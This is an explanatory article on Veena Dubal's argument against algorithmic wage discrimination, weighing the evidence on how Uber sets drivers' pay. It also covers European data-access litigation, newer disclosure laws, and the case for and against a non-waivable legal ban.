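# Veena Dubal's proposal to ban algorithmic wage discrimination, and the bills that followed

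## What algorithmic wage discrimination is and what the evidence shows

Algorithmic wage discrimination is the use of software and detailed data to pay workers different amounts for much the same work. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, has followed ride-hail drivers and their campaigns since 2014. In her 2023 Columbia Law Review article, *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, she set out the idea and argued that the law should ban the practice. Her main example is the ride-hail company Uber, which treats its American drivers as independent contractors, outside the minimum-wage and overtime rules that protect employees. The idea has since reached state legislatures, where supporters of a ban usually call the practice "surveillance wages".

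### The definition

Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as a practice in which "individual workers are paid different hourly wages" for "broadly similar work". The firm calculates those wages with "ever-changing formulas", using "granular data" on workers' locations, each worker's behavior, demand, supply, "or other factors".

Algorithmic wage discrimination covers differences in pay between individuals, such as two drivers of the same sex, race and experience who earn different amounts for similar shifts. Dubal also objects that a single worker's pay for the same hours may vary widely from one day to the next.

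The wage is measured by the hour, although these workers are not paid that way. Uber pays by the trip, so a driver's hourly wage is their trip earnings divided by the time spent at work, including waiting. A firm can therefore lower a worker's hourly wage by sending fewer trips, without changing the pay for any trip. For this reason, Dubal counts decisions about who gets which work as part of the practice, along with decisions about what the work pays.

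The formulas keep changing, so a driver who has learned what pays well may soon find that it no longer does. "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes," a part-time driver in Los Angeles told Dubal.

The definition is broad because its list of data is joined by "or", so any one kind of data is enough. It would cover pay that varied only with demand on a particular street, even if every driver there got the same rate. It would also cover pay based on a prediction of the least a particular driver will accept. This personalized pay is more alarming, but evidence of fluctuating pay is far easier to find, and much of the dispute between Dubal and Uber comes from conflating the two.

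Ordinary commissions and bonuses also make pay vary, but a salesperson on commission knows the rate beforehand and can work out what a sale will bring. The drivers Dubal describes cannot calculate their pay in advance because the company keeps the formula secret. Dubal acknowledges that commissions and bonuses have critics too, some of whom link them to pay gaps by sex and race.

Algorithmic wage discrimination more closely resembles price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay, as with coupons and student discounts. In 2017 Uber's head of product told Bloomberg that the company used machine learning to estimate what groups of riders would pay on particular routes at particular hours. Whether ride-hail companies also set prices for individual riders is disputed. When Consumer Reports compared fares in 2026, the median gap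 between the lowest and highest price groupings on its test routes was 42.4%. Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, challenged the method and said that they do not personalize base fares.

Dubal claims that firms have extended price discrimination to labor, where the firm is the buyer and looks for the lowest pay a worker will accept. Economists call this amount the reservation wage, and normally only the worker knows it. In CBS News' 2023 report *How companies get inside gig workers' heads with "algorithmic wage discrimination"*, Dubal described that private knowledge as a source of bargaining power, which a firm can remove by recording what a worker has accepted before.

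"Discrimination" here has the economist's meaning of paying different workers different wages. American law already forbids employers to pay people less because of their race, sex, religion, national origin, age or disability, but those laws don't stop a firm from paying every worker a different wage for unrelated reasons. Dubal still sees a link between the two kinds of discrimination, because most workers under such systems are immigrants or members of racial minorities (Lyft estimates the minority share of its American workforce at 73%). Lower pay in this sector therefore disproportionately affects these groups even if the software takes no account of race.

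Dubal distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic wage discrimination, simplifying a longer list by Zephyr Teachout, another law professor. Some firms base pay on productivity alone, which Dubal finds mostly among employees. Others also use supply, demand and personal data to keep labor costs down, which she finds mostly in app-based work by contractors. Even simple performance scoring can go wrong. In a case that the White House cited in 2022, cameras in Amazon delivery vans lowered drivers' scores when other cars cut them off. The small firms that employ the drivers rely on bonuses tied to those scores to pay wages.

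Dubal also insists on the word "wage", where earlier writers had referred to labor "prices". She argues that Americans have long regarded price controls as interference with the free market but accept minimum-wage and overtime laws as a normal part of economic life. Calling a driver's pay a price therefore makes it harder to argue that the state should regulate it. By using "wage", Dubal also rejects Uber's description of itself as a technology company whose users include drivers, which would make their pay another instance of "dynamic pricing".

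### How Uber sets a driver's pay

A company that wants its workers to count as contractors has a reason not to give them orders, because control over how people work is the main legal sign that they are employees. Uber therefore uses financial incentives to influence what drivers do.

For years Uber calculated a driver's base fare from a rate card, with one rate per mile and another per minute. Uber first stopped tying this pay to what passengers paid. Morris (2017), in *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers*, described a scheme in 14 major markets under which Uber could raise a passenger's fare according to destination and time of day while still paying the driver by the mile and minute. In 2022, Uber began to replace the rate card with upfront pricing, in which the driver sees a fixed sum for the trip and can accept or decline it, but does not see how Uber calculated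 it. According to Jyotsana Kala (2026), a doctoral student in economics at Dubal's university, in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the change reached six states in March 2022 and 25 more that September, while 15 others in the study kept the rate card. Kala pieced together these dates from drivers' accounts.

Drivers did gain information from the change. In most cities, they now see the destination and the pay before accepting a trip, whereas under the rate card they knew only roughly how far away the passenger was.

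Uber adds surge pay to the base fare where ride requests exceed available drivers. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) gives the example of a concert, where higher fares draw drivers to the venue as the crowd leaves and passengers who can wait do so. But drivers told Dubal that colleagues in the same area see different surge amounts, and that a surge may vanish by the time they get there. One man who worked the San Francisco airport had stopped responding to surges, and drivers on a group chat that Dubal joined warned one another of "fake" ones. In a 2019 journal article, the management scholars Harish Guda and Upender Subramanian proposed that platforms could misreport demand to steer workers, but their proposal is theoretical and is not evidence that Uber does this.

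Quests are bonuses for completing a set number of trips in a set period, such as $50 to $200 for a hundred trips in a week. Uber does not offer them every week or to every driver, according to an organizer Dubal interviewed, and the amounts differ among the drivers who get them.

How Uber assigns trips matters as much as any of these payments. Drivers spend roughly 40% of their time waiting, and Uber does not pay them for it. Dubal reasons that the company wants many drivers on the road to meet sudden demand, so it has a motive to make each driver wait between trips for as long as that driver will tolerate. She adds that Uber's software may predict how long that is, but this is conjecture. Uber says it matches drivers and riders to reduce waiting for everyone. Kala's data partly support this: waits in the sample averaged about 17 minutes, and upfront pricing cut them by roughly 1.6 minutes,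 though an average can fall while some people wait longer.

Waiting is also unpaid under Proposition 22, which California voters passed in November 2020 after Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign. The measure keeps drivers as contractors and guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for engaged time, which runs from accepting a trip to completing it. A driver who gets no trips is guaranteed nothing, and the guarantee reaches the ordinary minimum wage only for a driver who is engaged for at least five-sixths of the shift (1 ÷ 1.2). At California's 2025 minimum of $16.50, the guaranteed rate is $19.80 per engaged hour. A driver who waits 40% of the time is engaged for 36 minutes of each hour and is guaranteed $11.88, not counting expenses or the per-mile payment toward the car.

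Dubal writes that Proposition 22 legalized algorithmic wage discrimination, though more exactly it legalized unpaid waiting, which is one part of what she means by the term. A 2022 Washington State law also legalized unpaid waiting, but it set rates of $1.17 a mile and 34 cents a minute, a formula that any driver can check. Dubal notes that the Washington law does not address data collection or bonuses that vary from driver to driver.

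### What drivers report and what they earn

Dubal's own evidence is ethnographic. Over more than eight years, she spent thousands of hours with Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing for better conditions, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She sat in on meetings, joined group chats, interviewed drivers and, at their request, spoke at hearings. This method is well suited to studying how people experience such pay. It is weaker evidence of how common their experiences are, because drivers who join a campaign are likely to be those with grievances, and it gives no direct access to the software.

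Reporters have picked up the case of a driver whom Dubal calls Domingo. He had finished 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus, which he had budgeted for groceries. It was ten at night in a busy area, and the last trip took 45 minutes to arrive. He suspected that the app was passing him over for drivers further from their bonuses, who would cost Uber less, but said he had no way to verify it. The same complaint, that trips slow down as drivers near the target, appears 28 times in interviews and field notes from 2020 to 2022. This is good evidence that the belief is widespread among these drivers, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. A long wait is more memorable on the 96th trip than on the 40th, so testing the belief would require Uber's dispatch records.

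Many drivers compared the work to gambling. "The house always wins," said one. Nicole Moore, a leader of the drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United, thinks that an occasional very good fare keeps drivers from giving up when they otherwise would, and drivers pass around screenshots of such fares for months. Dubal objects that people should not have to bear a gambler's uncertainty as a condition of their work. This objection does not depend on proof that Uber tailors offers to individuals, because unpredictable pay would do the same harm even if the software treated everyone alike.

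Dubal cites a pay figure of $6.20 an hour, after expenses and lost benefits. It comes from a study by Rideshare Drivers United and the National Equity Atlas, which used records from 55 California drivers between 1 November and 12 December 2021. The sample is small, it covers six weeks, and a campaigning group helped to assemble it. California drivers were still on the rate card at the time, so the study bears on pay under Proposition 22 but cannot show how upfront pricing affected pay. A low average also cannot show whether two drivers would have received different offers for the same trip.

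Estimates of this kind also depend heavily on which expenses are subtracted. In 2020, a Cornell team whose work Uber and Lyft funded estimated that the typical Seattle driver earned about $23 an hour. James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists working for the city, arrived at $9.74 from similar data. The difference came largely from whether the costs of owning the car were counted.

Dubal also draws on a 2021 study of more than a million drivers by Cody Cook and co-authors, among them Uber's chief economist Jonathan Hall. They found that someone who drives 30 hours a week tends to earn slightly less per hour than someone who drives 20. Dubal takes this as confirmation of what drivers had told her, and it does run against the expectation that extra hours pay at least as well as the first ones. But the same sentence of the study reports significant financial gains from experience, which fits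 poorly with the drivers' belief that Uber rewards newcomers and then lets their pay fall. Cook and co-authors also found that women earned about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch system used a driver's sex. They attributed the gap to experience, driving speed and how surge and idle time work. Dubal replies that Uber designed the system that rewards those things. The study appeared before upfront pricing, so its findings are not a test of it.

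### Whether pay is personal

Uber denies that it sets pay person by person. In a December 2021 letter to Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' access to their data, the company called the suggestion that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal responds, "We have no way to judge the accuracy of this statement." Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch similarly said in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that he had no evidence that Uber was personalizing pay, but that the secrecy made it impossible to check.

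Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made the denial less clear in February 2024. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, he told investors that Uber could get better at targeting different trips to different drivers, using their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". A spokesperson then told Computer Weekly, for *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*, that he had meant drivers' preferences, and that it was still "categorically false" to say that personal data determined individual pay. Both statements can be true, because Khosrowshahi was talking about which trips go to which drivers and the spokesperson about the price of a trip. Dubal's definition covers both, so targeting trips by past behavior would count as algorithmic wage discrimination if it led to different hourly earnings.

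In its 2026 transparency report, Uber says flatly that it does not personalize pricing, but a footnote limits this statement to products for consumers. Uber writes that drivers' upfront fares and "tailored promotions" rely on historic data from across the marketplace, but does not say whether this includes an individual driver's history. It does acknowledge one use of such history to allocate work. For safety reasons, a late-night request from a new rider may go first to an experienced driver with a good record on late-night trips.

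Some drivers have compared the offers they receive. In 2023 WFDD, an American public radio station, ran a story about two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly higher pay for one brother. The Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario, in *AI-Driven Pricing and Pay is Bad for Drivers and Customers* (2024), used screenshots to argue that different drivers may get different offers for the same trip. Such comparisons can show that offers differ, but not why. Uber says that it runs A/B tests, in which a company tries different versions of a feature on different users, so profiling is only one possible reason.

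Kala's study comes closest to a direct test. It uses data on 1.9 million trips by 647 Uber drivers in 46 states between January 2021 and June 2025, collected from drivers by the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, an academic group. Kala compared the change in pay where Uber introduced upfront pricing with the change over the same period where it kept the rate card, adjusting for distance, duration, place and time. Kala reports that average pay per trip fell under upfront pricing and that differences between drivers grew. Pay fell more for drivers who rejected fewer offers. In the main estimate, a driver who accepts every offer loses $1.27 a trip, and the loss shrinks by 11 cents for every ten percentage points added to the driver's rejection rate. At the sample's average rejection rate of 26%, the loss is about $1 a trip, on average base pay of $16.22. Fares also fell by about $2.88 a trip,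 and Kala takes this benefit to passengers as a reason to doubt blanket bans.

Kala also offers a model of how a company might learn what drivers will accept. In an invented example, a passenger pays $20, some drivers will do the trip for $8 and others only for $14, and Uber cannot tell them apart. Every driver accepts an offer of $14, which leaves Uber $6. An offer of $8 leaves Uber $12, but only the cheaper drivers accept it, so it earns Uber more on average only if they make up more than half of the pool. In general, the low offer earns more when the share of cheaper drivers exceeds (P − h)/(P − l), where P is the fare and h and l are the high and low reservation wages. A driver who accepts a low offer also reveals a low reservation wage, and Uber can pay that driver accordingly from then on. In the model, a driver who foresees this has reason to reject some early offers.

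The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one. Upfront pricing let drivers see the pay before accepting a trip, so choosy drivers could skip the poorly paid ones. That would raise their average pay and widen the gap with other drivers even if Uber offered everyone the same amounts. Separating the two explanations would require the offers that drivers rejected, which the data do not include. The rejection rates cover only each driver's latest three months, so they may partly reflect the new system.

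The estimates are also imprecise. Without the adjustment for rejection rates, the average fall in pay is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the link with rejection rates is significant only at the 10% level. Kala labels the April 2026 draft preliminary, and its estimates of the pay cut range from $0.69 to $2.41 a trip. Lasting differences between drivers account for about 2% of the variation in pay. The study therefore gives some reason to suspect personalization but falls well short of establishing it. Drivers in Europe are pressing related claims in court. They allege that Uber's pay system has breached privacy laws and pushed down earnings (Booth 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*).

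Dubal writes that even if the companies do not take advantage of vulnerable workers' willingness to settle for less by offering them less, they and other employers could. This argument presents the ban as a preventive measure. Firms do not do everything they could, so the argument is only as strong as the signs that they are starting to use this capability.

In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (Equitable Growth, 2025), Dubal and Wilneida Negrón looked for signs of algorithmic wage discrimination outside gig work. They reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing labor and judged 20 to be at high risk of enabling it. Five of the 20 made tools for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery and one for manufacturing, while the other nine sold across industries. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or human-resources systems. Some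 of the products shape pay bands and bonus tiers for a whole workforce, and Dubal and Negrón expect these to hold wages down without making pay vary much from day to day. Others feed into calculations of what an individual earns.

The audit examines what the products can do, but it doesn't measure anyone's pay. Its authors hedge about actual use, writing that some tools are "very likely" to result in automated wage calculations and that they "suspect" how customers use others. They name large companies as customers, but an employer may buy software to score calls or assign tasks and never connect it to wages. Finding out whether employers make that connection would require their payroll records from before and after they installed the software.

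## Why Dubal thinks disclosure and data access are not enough

Many drivers' groups have begun by asking for information about their pay. Rideshare Drivers United in California and Worker Info Exchange in Britain both want drivers to be able to see and contest the data companies collect from their work, and to get an explanation of the algorithms used to pay and direct them. This remedy is milder than a ban because companies could still vary pay for good reasons. It could also settle factual disputes, such as whether Uber slows down trips for drivers close to a bonus. Dubal supports these campaigns but argues that they cannot end algorithmic wage discrimination.

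### What European law offers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving. Under Article 15, people can ask a company what personal data it holds about them and how it uses that data, and can get a copy.

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Article 22 in principle forbids decisions made by software without real human involvement if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make them if the person has consented or if a contract with that person requires them. It must then let the person contest the decision and ask a human to reconsider it. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

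A driver who wants Uber to explain its pay calculations under these articles must therefore show that software alone makes the decision and that the effect is significant.

### James Farrar's case against Uber

James Farrar, a former Uber driver, became interested in data during a lawsuit that he and another driver, Yaseen Aslam, brought against Uber in Britain in 2015 for the minimum wage and other protections. Uber came to the tribunal with records of every hour Farrar had worked and every job he had accepted or rejected, and tried to use them against him. The drivers won in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021. Farrar founded Worker Info Exchange to help workers get such records, but he also wanted to know what Uber had inferred from them. "How has it profiled me?" he asked in an interview. "How does that affect my earnings?"

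The drivers took their data requests to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021, the district court found they had not shown that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers significantly affected them. It also refused their request about upfront pricing. According to Dubal, the judges thought the drivers had shown only "a wish to gain insight" and no intention of checking whether Uber was handling their data correctly and lawfully. But in the drivers' case against Ola, a rival app, the court ordered the company to explain its automatic deductions from drivers' pay for rides its software classified as invalid.

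The companies had also argued that drivers were abusing their data rights by using them to gain bargaining power. The court rejected this argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. A union can therefore use access rights to prepare for negotiations.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the refusal and ruled that Uber must explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles to set their pay. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, the explanation had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. Uber had a month to comply. The court also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithm's decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

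That October, the district court found that Uber had failed to explain its automated dismissal of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber almost €825 million, again over automated decisions to close drivers' accounts, and Uber said it would appeal. The fine followed a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Both penalties concerned dismissal, so neither is evidence that Uber has explained or changed its pay system.

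Worker Info Exchange returned to court over pay in September 2026. Booth reports that the claim relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain. The writ, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, accuses Uber of training its algorithms on drivers' data unlawfully and without telling them enough. The claimants also argue that Uber's automated decisions breach Article 22 and that none of the exceptions applies. They seek damages and an order to stop, rather than just an explanation. Uber denies the allegations and says it does not use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalize pay offers.

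The new claim relies on the GDPR's prohibitions as well as its rights to information. Dubal anticipated this in 2023, when she wrote that transparency requests are ineffectual without a ban under Article 22 or a collective agreement. But even if the drivers win, a ban under Article 22 would be weaker than the one she proposes, because the article allows exceptions for consent and contracts and does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part.

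### Dubal's argument against relying on disclosure

Dubal's central claim is that low and unpredictable wages result mainly from the way well-financed firms extract value from workers who have little institutional power to resist, rather than from secrecy. A driver could learn exactly why this week's bonus is smaller than last week's without being paid any more.

This argument is persuasive about low pay but less so about unpredictable pay, since drivers cannot predict their earnings partly because they cannot see the formula. Washington State's published rates per mile and minute largely solve that problem for the trip itself, but they do so because the law sets minimum rates that the company cannot cut at will. A published formula that Uber could change next week would be much less useful to a driver planning next month's rent.

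Dubal also argues that pay systems change faster than workers can file requests and win lawsuits. In the Amsterdam litigation, for example, Uber had already introduced a new pricing system in London by the time the appeal court ruled in April 2023. But this objection applies to disclosure on request. A law could instead require a company to publish each change to its formula before the change took effect, so drivers would not have to sue to find out about it.

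Courts have also used transparency rights mainly to look for mistakes and breaches of the law. If Uber calculates two drivers' pay accurately and lawfully, but pays them differently for the same work, an explanation gives neither of them grounds for complaint. Dubal sees the same limitation in the White House's account of the cameras in Amazon's delivery vans. The White House treated the cameras' errors as the harm and did not question a pay system that depended on the cameras. Her point shows that disclosure must be paired with a rule about fair pay, which could be a ban, but could also be a higher minimum wage that covers waiting time.

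Finally, Dubal argues that knowing how a system works does not give workers the power to negotiate over it. This seems at odds with her view that a firm gains bargaining power by learning the least a worker will accept, since the corresponding information should then help the worker. For a driver, that would be the passenger's fare, which limits what Uber can pay without losing money on the trip. Yet a driver who knows the fare and considers the offer too low can only decline it. Uber can then send the trip to someone else, so knowing the fare becomes valuable when many drivers can refuse together.

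Even a recognized union may not give workers that power. The British union GMB reached an agreement with Uber in 2021, but Dubal writes that the agreement appears to forgo bargaining over pay altogether.

### Data cooperatives

Some workers have tried to collect the data themselves through data cooperatives, which are worker-owned bodies that pool their members' work data to analyze or sell. Dubal's main example is Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hail and delivery workers led by the labor organizer Hays Witt. It helped members calculate their true hourly earnings and figure out the best times to work and which app paid more. It also sold pooled data to cities and transportation agencies, and members shared the profits.

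Dubal doubts that this kind of advice stays useful for long, because Uber keeps changing its formulas. A cooperative may find out what pays well sooner than one driver could, but it cannot stop Uber from changing the formulas again.

Drawing on the work of fellow law professor Salomé Viljoen, Dubal also argues that workers who sell their data cannot know whether buyers will use it to make decisions that harm other people, or even the workers themselves.

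The cooperative's reliance on a data broker troubles Dubal most. Members of Driver's Seat could record each trip by hand, which she considers unrealistic for most workers, or let the cooperative import their records through Argyle, a company that sells data about gig workers. The watchdog group Coworker.org has flagged Argyle for potentially fraudulent practices, including phishing workers for their employment data. Dubal writes that Argyle and a partner firm, DigiSure, use such data to sell insurance to gig workers and to deny it to them. She asks whether companies could also use records from Driver's Seat to target members with payday loans or to keep them in a wage bracket based on past income, but she does not identify a member harmed in this way.

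The problem with Argyle arises because workers' records are hard to get out of the apps. If platforms had to give workers complete records in a usable format, a cooperative would have less need for a broker. The Amsterdam appeal court moved in this direction when it ruled that a PDF did not count as a machine-readable copy. This objection to cooperatives therefore also supports stronger access rights.

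Dubal's more fundamental objection is that owning or selling the data takes its collection for granted. She proposes "data abolition", which aims to end digital data extraction at work through legislation or union contracts. The name comes from "abolition democracy", a term W. E. B. Du Bois used in his history of Reconstruction after the American Civil War. Taken literally, data abolition would deprive workers of useful evidence. Dubal notes that pooled data has helped some workers challenge suspensions caused by faulty facial recognition or location checks.

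Dubal still calls transparency campaigns essential for building workers' power and says they are the only tools workers have under existing law. She also credits cooperatives with helping regulators in several cities and states understand drivers' low and erratic earnings. One cooperative, Driver's Seat, helped produce the Rideshare Drivers United study of pay in California.

### What drivers' own records revealed

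Later research shows how much workers can learn through access rights. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. Their partner, Worker Info Exchange, requested the data from Uber on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, and the researchers had to work out which payment belonged to which trip.

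They compared the years before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in early 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed 25% of each fare, but under dynamic pricing the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 when counting all the time drivers were available for work. On Uber's definition, which excludes time spent waiting for a request, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91.

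The first of these drops is about 14% and the second about 3%, so most of the loss came from longer waits. The averages imply that the share of working time drivers were paid for fell from roughly 60% to 53%. Even a complete explanation of how Uber prices a trip would not have revealed most of this loss.

The average also does not show the differences between drivers. Of the 114 with records for the full two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

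Drivers learned more about Uber's share of fares from the underlying records than from the average the company chose to publish. Uber had said that its average cut remained stable, and the study confirmed a mean of 25%. But its cut from the median driver rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half of the fare. It tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares, and it lost money on some other trips. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers its average cut for the week, an average that obscures this pattern.

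Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience under the old system would help a driver predict pay under the new one. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and a score below zero is worse than always guessing the average. The model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, which supports Dubal's point that knowledge becomes obsolete. But the model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so workers with enough pooled data might be able to learn the new patterns. The 2023 result is also less clear-cut than it looks, because models trained on 2016 and 2017 trips predicted that year's pay fairly well, which is hard to explain if Uber had completely broken with its earlier pay patterns.

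The drivers in the study had volunteered through a campaign group and were a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain. The researchers do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. They say that getting the data took sustained pressure on the platforms, often with complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

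### Newer disclosure laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive should make some of this effort unnecessary. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026) explain in *The EU Platform Work Directive* that member states must presume platform workers are employees unless the platform can prove otherwise. The Directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed workers, which is important because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors.

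The Directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings, including the price of individual jobs. Platforms must disclose the main factors these systems use and how a worker's personal data or behavior influences the result. The Directive bans the use of some data, such as information about a worker's emotional state, but it does not forbid individualized pay.

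California took a similar approach in privacy regulations completed in 2025. From January 2027, covered businesses that use software in place of human judgment to decide pay must notify workers in advance and explain the system's logic on request. Workers can opt out of some automated decisions, but a business need not offer an opt-out from a system used only to set pay or allocate work if the system works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully. A system could meet both conditions and still pay two drivers differently for the same trip, which is the gap Dubal identified in the European cases.

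These rules are too new to show whether disclosure raises pay. Kala estimated that average pay per trip fell when upfront pricing gave American drivers more information about each trip before they accepted it, but this is a poor test of disclosure because Uber changed how it calculated pay at the same time. Colorado may offer a better test, since a 2024 law there requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Binns and colleagues credit FairFare, a project that pools drivers' data, with influencing the law. Researchers could compare how drivers' earnings changed in Colorado after the law took effect with how they changed in states that made no such change to their rules.

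### Combining disclosure with a ban

The best case for disclosure is that regulators and unions need it to enforce other rules. The Federation of American Scientists' June 2026 memo, *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, recommends that states combine disclosure with a ban on employers and software vendors using personal data unrelated to the job to set pay, including scores bought from data brokers. The ban would cover contractors whose pay an algorithm determines. Employers could still pay more for seniority, skills, night shifts or performance, if the performance measures were transparent and tied to the job. The ban is therefore narrower than Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination, which includes some pay based on productivity alone.

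Employers would also have to keep a log of every change software made to a worker's hours or pay, with the rule and data behind it. Workers would have a right to an explanation and a prompt correction. Unions could obtain aggregate reports and write contracts that reopen bargaining when an employer changes its pay rules or software. These proposals answer Dubal's objection about speed better than individual requests do, because the records would exist before anyone asked for them. But bargaining rights would help only workers who have a union.

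Most of the memo's examples are payroll mistakes. Oregon state workers reached a $15 million settlement over wage errors linked to new payroll software. Such cases show that faulty software can cost workers a lot of money, but not that employers are using surveillance to personalize wages. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the practice may not yet be widespread outside gig work and wants states to act before it spreads.

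The logs would matter even if a state adopted a much broader ban. A pay slip shows how much a worker received but not which data produced the figure. Without a record of the calculation, an inspector would struggle to tell whether an employer had used forbidden data. The Federation therefore proposes that when an employer has not kept the required records, the law should presume a worker's reasonable account of hours and pay to be correct.

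## What a non-waivable ban would forbid

In the last four pages of her article, Dubal proposes "a statutory or regulatory nonwaivable ban on algorithmic wage discrimination", which would include a ban on digitalized piece pay (pay per task, in an amount that software sets).

In a footnote, Dubal sketches one form the ban could take in ride-hail and food delivery. Companies could set pay using only data on distance, driving time, location and time of day. Every worker would also receive the same wage floor for all hours worked, which for Dubal includes time spent waiting for a trip.

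The main text and the footnote are hard to reconcile. Uber's old rate card based pay on distance and driving time, but drivers still earned their pay by the trip. A strict ban on digitalized piece pay would therefore forbid the rate card, while the footnote would allow it if the company also paid the floor.

### Why workers could not sign it away

The federal minimum wage is non-waivable in the same sense. An employee who agrees in writing to work for $5 an hour can still claim the legal minimum of $7.25. If such agreements were binding, employers could demand one from every applicant, and the people who most needed work would be the most likely to sign.

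Uber and Lyft set drivers' pay terms in contracts that they often update and send out through the app, and drivers must accept the new terms to keep working. If drivers could waive the ban, the companies would only need to add a waiver to the next update. The European rule on automated decisions has this weakness because it allows an exception for consent.

The drawback of a non-waivable rule is that it also binds workers who would rather gamble on variable pay. A driver who earns well from quests could not opt back in.

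### Why Dubal wants a new law

Minimum-wage and anti-discrimination laws leave algorithmic wage discrimination legal. Making drivers employees would give them a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to form a union. But Dubal argues in Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* that Uber could still personalize their pay, because the minimum wage is low and the law has exceptions for waiting time. She gives the example of a staffing platform that offers a nurse less than her colleague for the same work, based on what the nurse accepted last time or how much she owes. Teachout had made the same point about employees in The Nation in January 2022.

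Three California drivers tried antitrust law instead. In *Gill v. Uber*, filed in June 2022, they accused Uber and Lyft of fixing prices. Their lawyers at Towards Justice, a Colorado nonprofit, argued that the companies could not deny drivers both the protections of employment and the independence of a real contractor, such as control over prices. The drivers asked the court to stop the companies from basing pay on "hidden algorithms" rather than transparent rates per mile, minute or trip.

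The case never reached a judgment on those pay systems. It moved to federal court, where a judge sent it back to state court in December 2022, according to Law360's *Gill et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2022). In 2023 the state court ordered the drivers into arbitration, a private process that takes the place of a trial, and in March 2024 they dropped the suit (Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in California Drop Wage Price-Fixing Suit* (2024)). The drivers' lawyers had tried to avoid arbitration by limiting the proposed class to drivers who had opted out of at least one company's arbitration clause.

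Dubal had already pointed out that a victory would bind only Uber and Lyft. Other firms could carry on, especially those whose workers are employees. Teachout thinks courts might eventually treat personalized wages as an unfair trade practice, but in October 2024 she knew of no such case, according to Fordham Law News' *Slate* (2024).

The end of *Gill* also shows a problem with Dubal's ban. Even if no contract can remove a worker's right, the worker may still have to pursue it alone before a private arbitrator. In their 2025 report for Equitable Growth, Dubal and Negrón recommend public as well as private enforcement. Public enforcement would help because a state agency suing in its own name is not bound by an arbitration clause in the driver's contract, which it did not sign.

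### Predictable pay and equal pay

Dubal's main objection to algorithmic wage discrimination is moral. She argues that a century of American law has taught people to expect predictable wages and equal pay for equal work.

Dubal bases her case for predictable pay on decisions from a period when the Supreme Court was hostile to wage regulation. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1909), the Court upheld a law that made mining companies pay for coal by its weight as it came out of the mine. Companies had been screening the coal first and paying only for what remained. Even in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), which struck down a minimum wage for women, the Court said it could understand a law requiring employers to pay in money, at regular intervals and for the value of the work. Dubal calls the principle behind these cases "calculative fairness" and argues that Uber violates it because drivers cannot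 check how the company values their work.

*McLean* does not fully support Dubal's proposed ban, however. The law in that case let employers keep paying miners by the piece but required them to measure the miners' output honestly. The modern equivalent would be a published, verifiable pay formula, which is closer to Washington State's mileage rates than to a ban.

Dubal bases her argument for equality on the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for men and women doing equal work. She reads it as expressing a wider principle that everyone in a firm should get the same pay for the same work. In her view, Congress only needed to address sex because men already earned about as much as other men in the same job. She cites no pay data for this, and the act allows pay differences based on seniority, merit or output. The wider principle therefore extends the law and needs its own defense.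 Many people would probably accept it for two drivers on identical trips, but it is harder to apply when one worker is more skilled.

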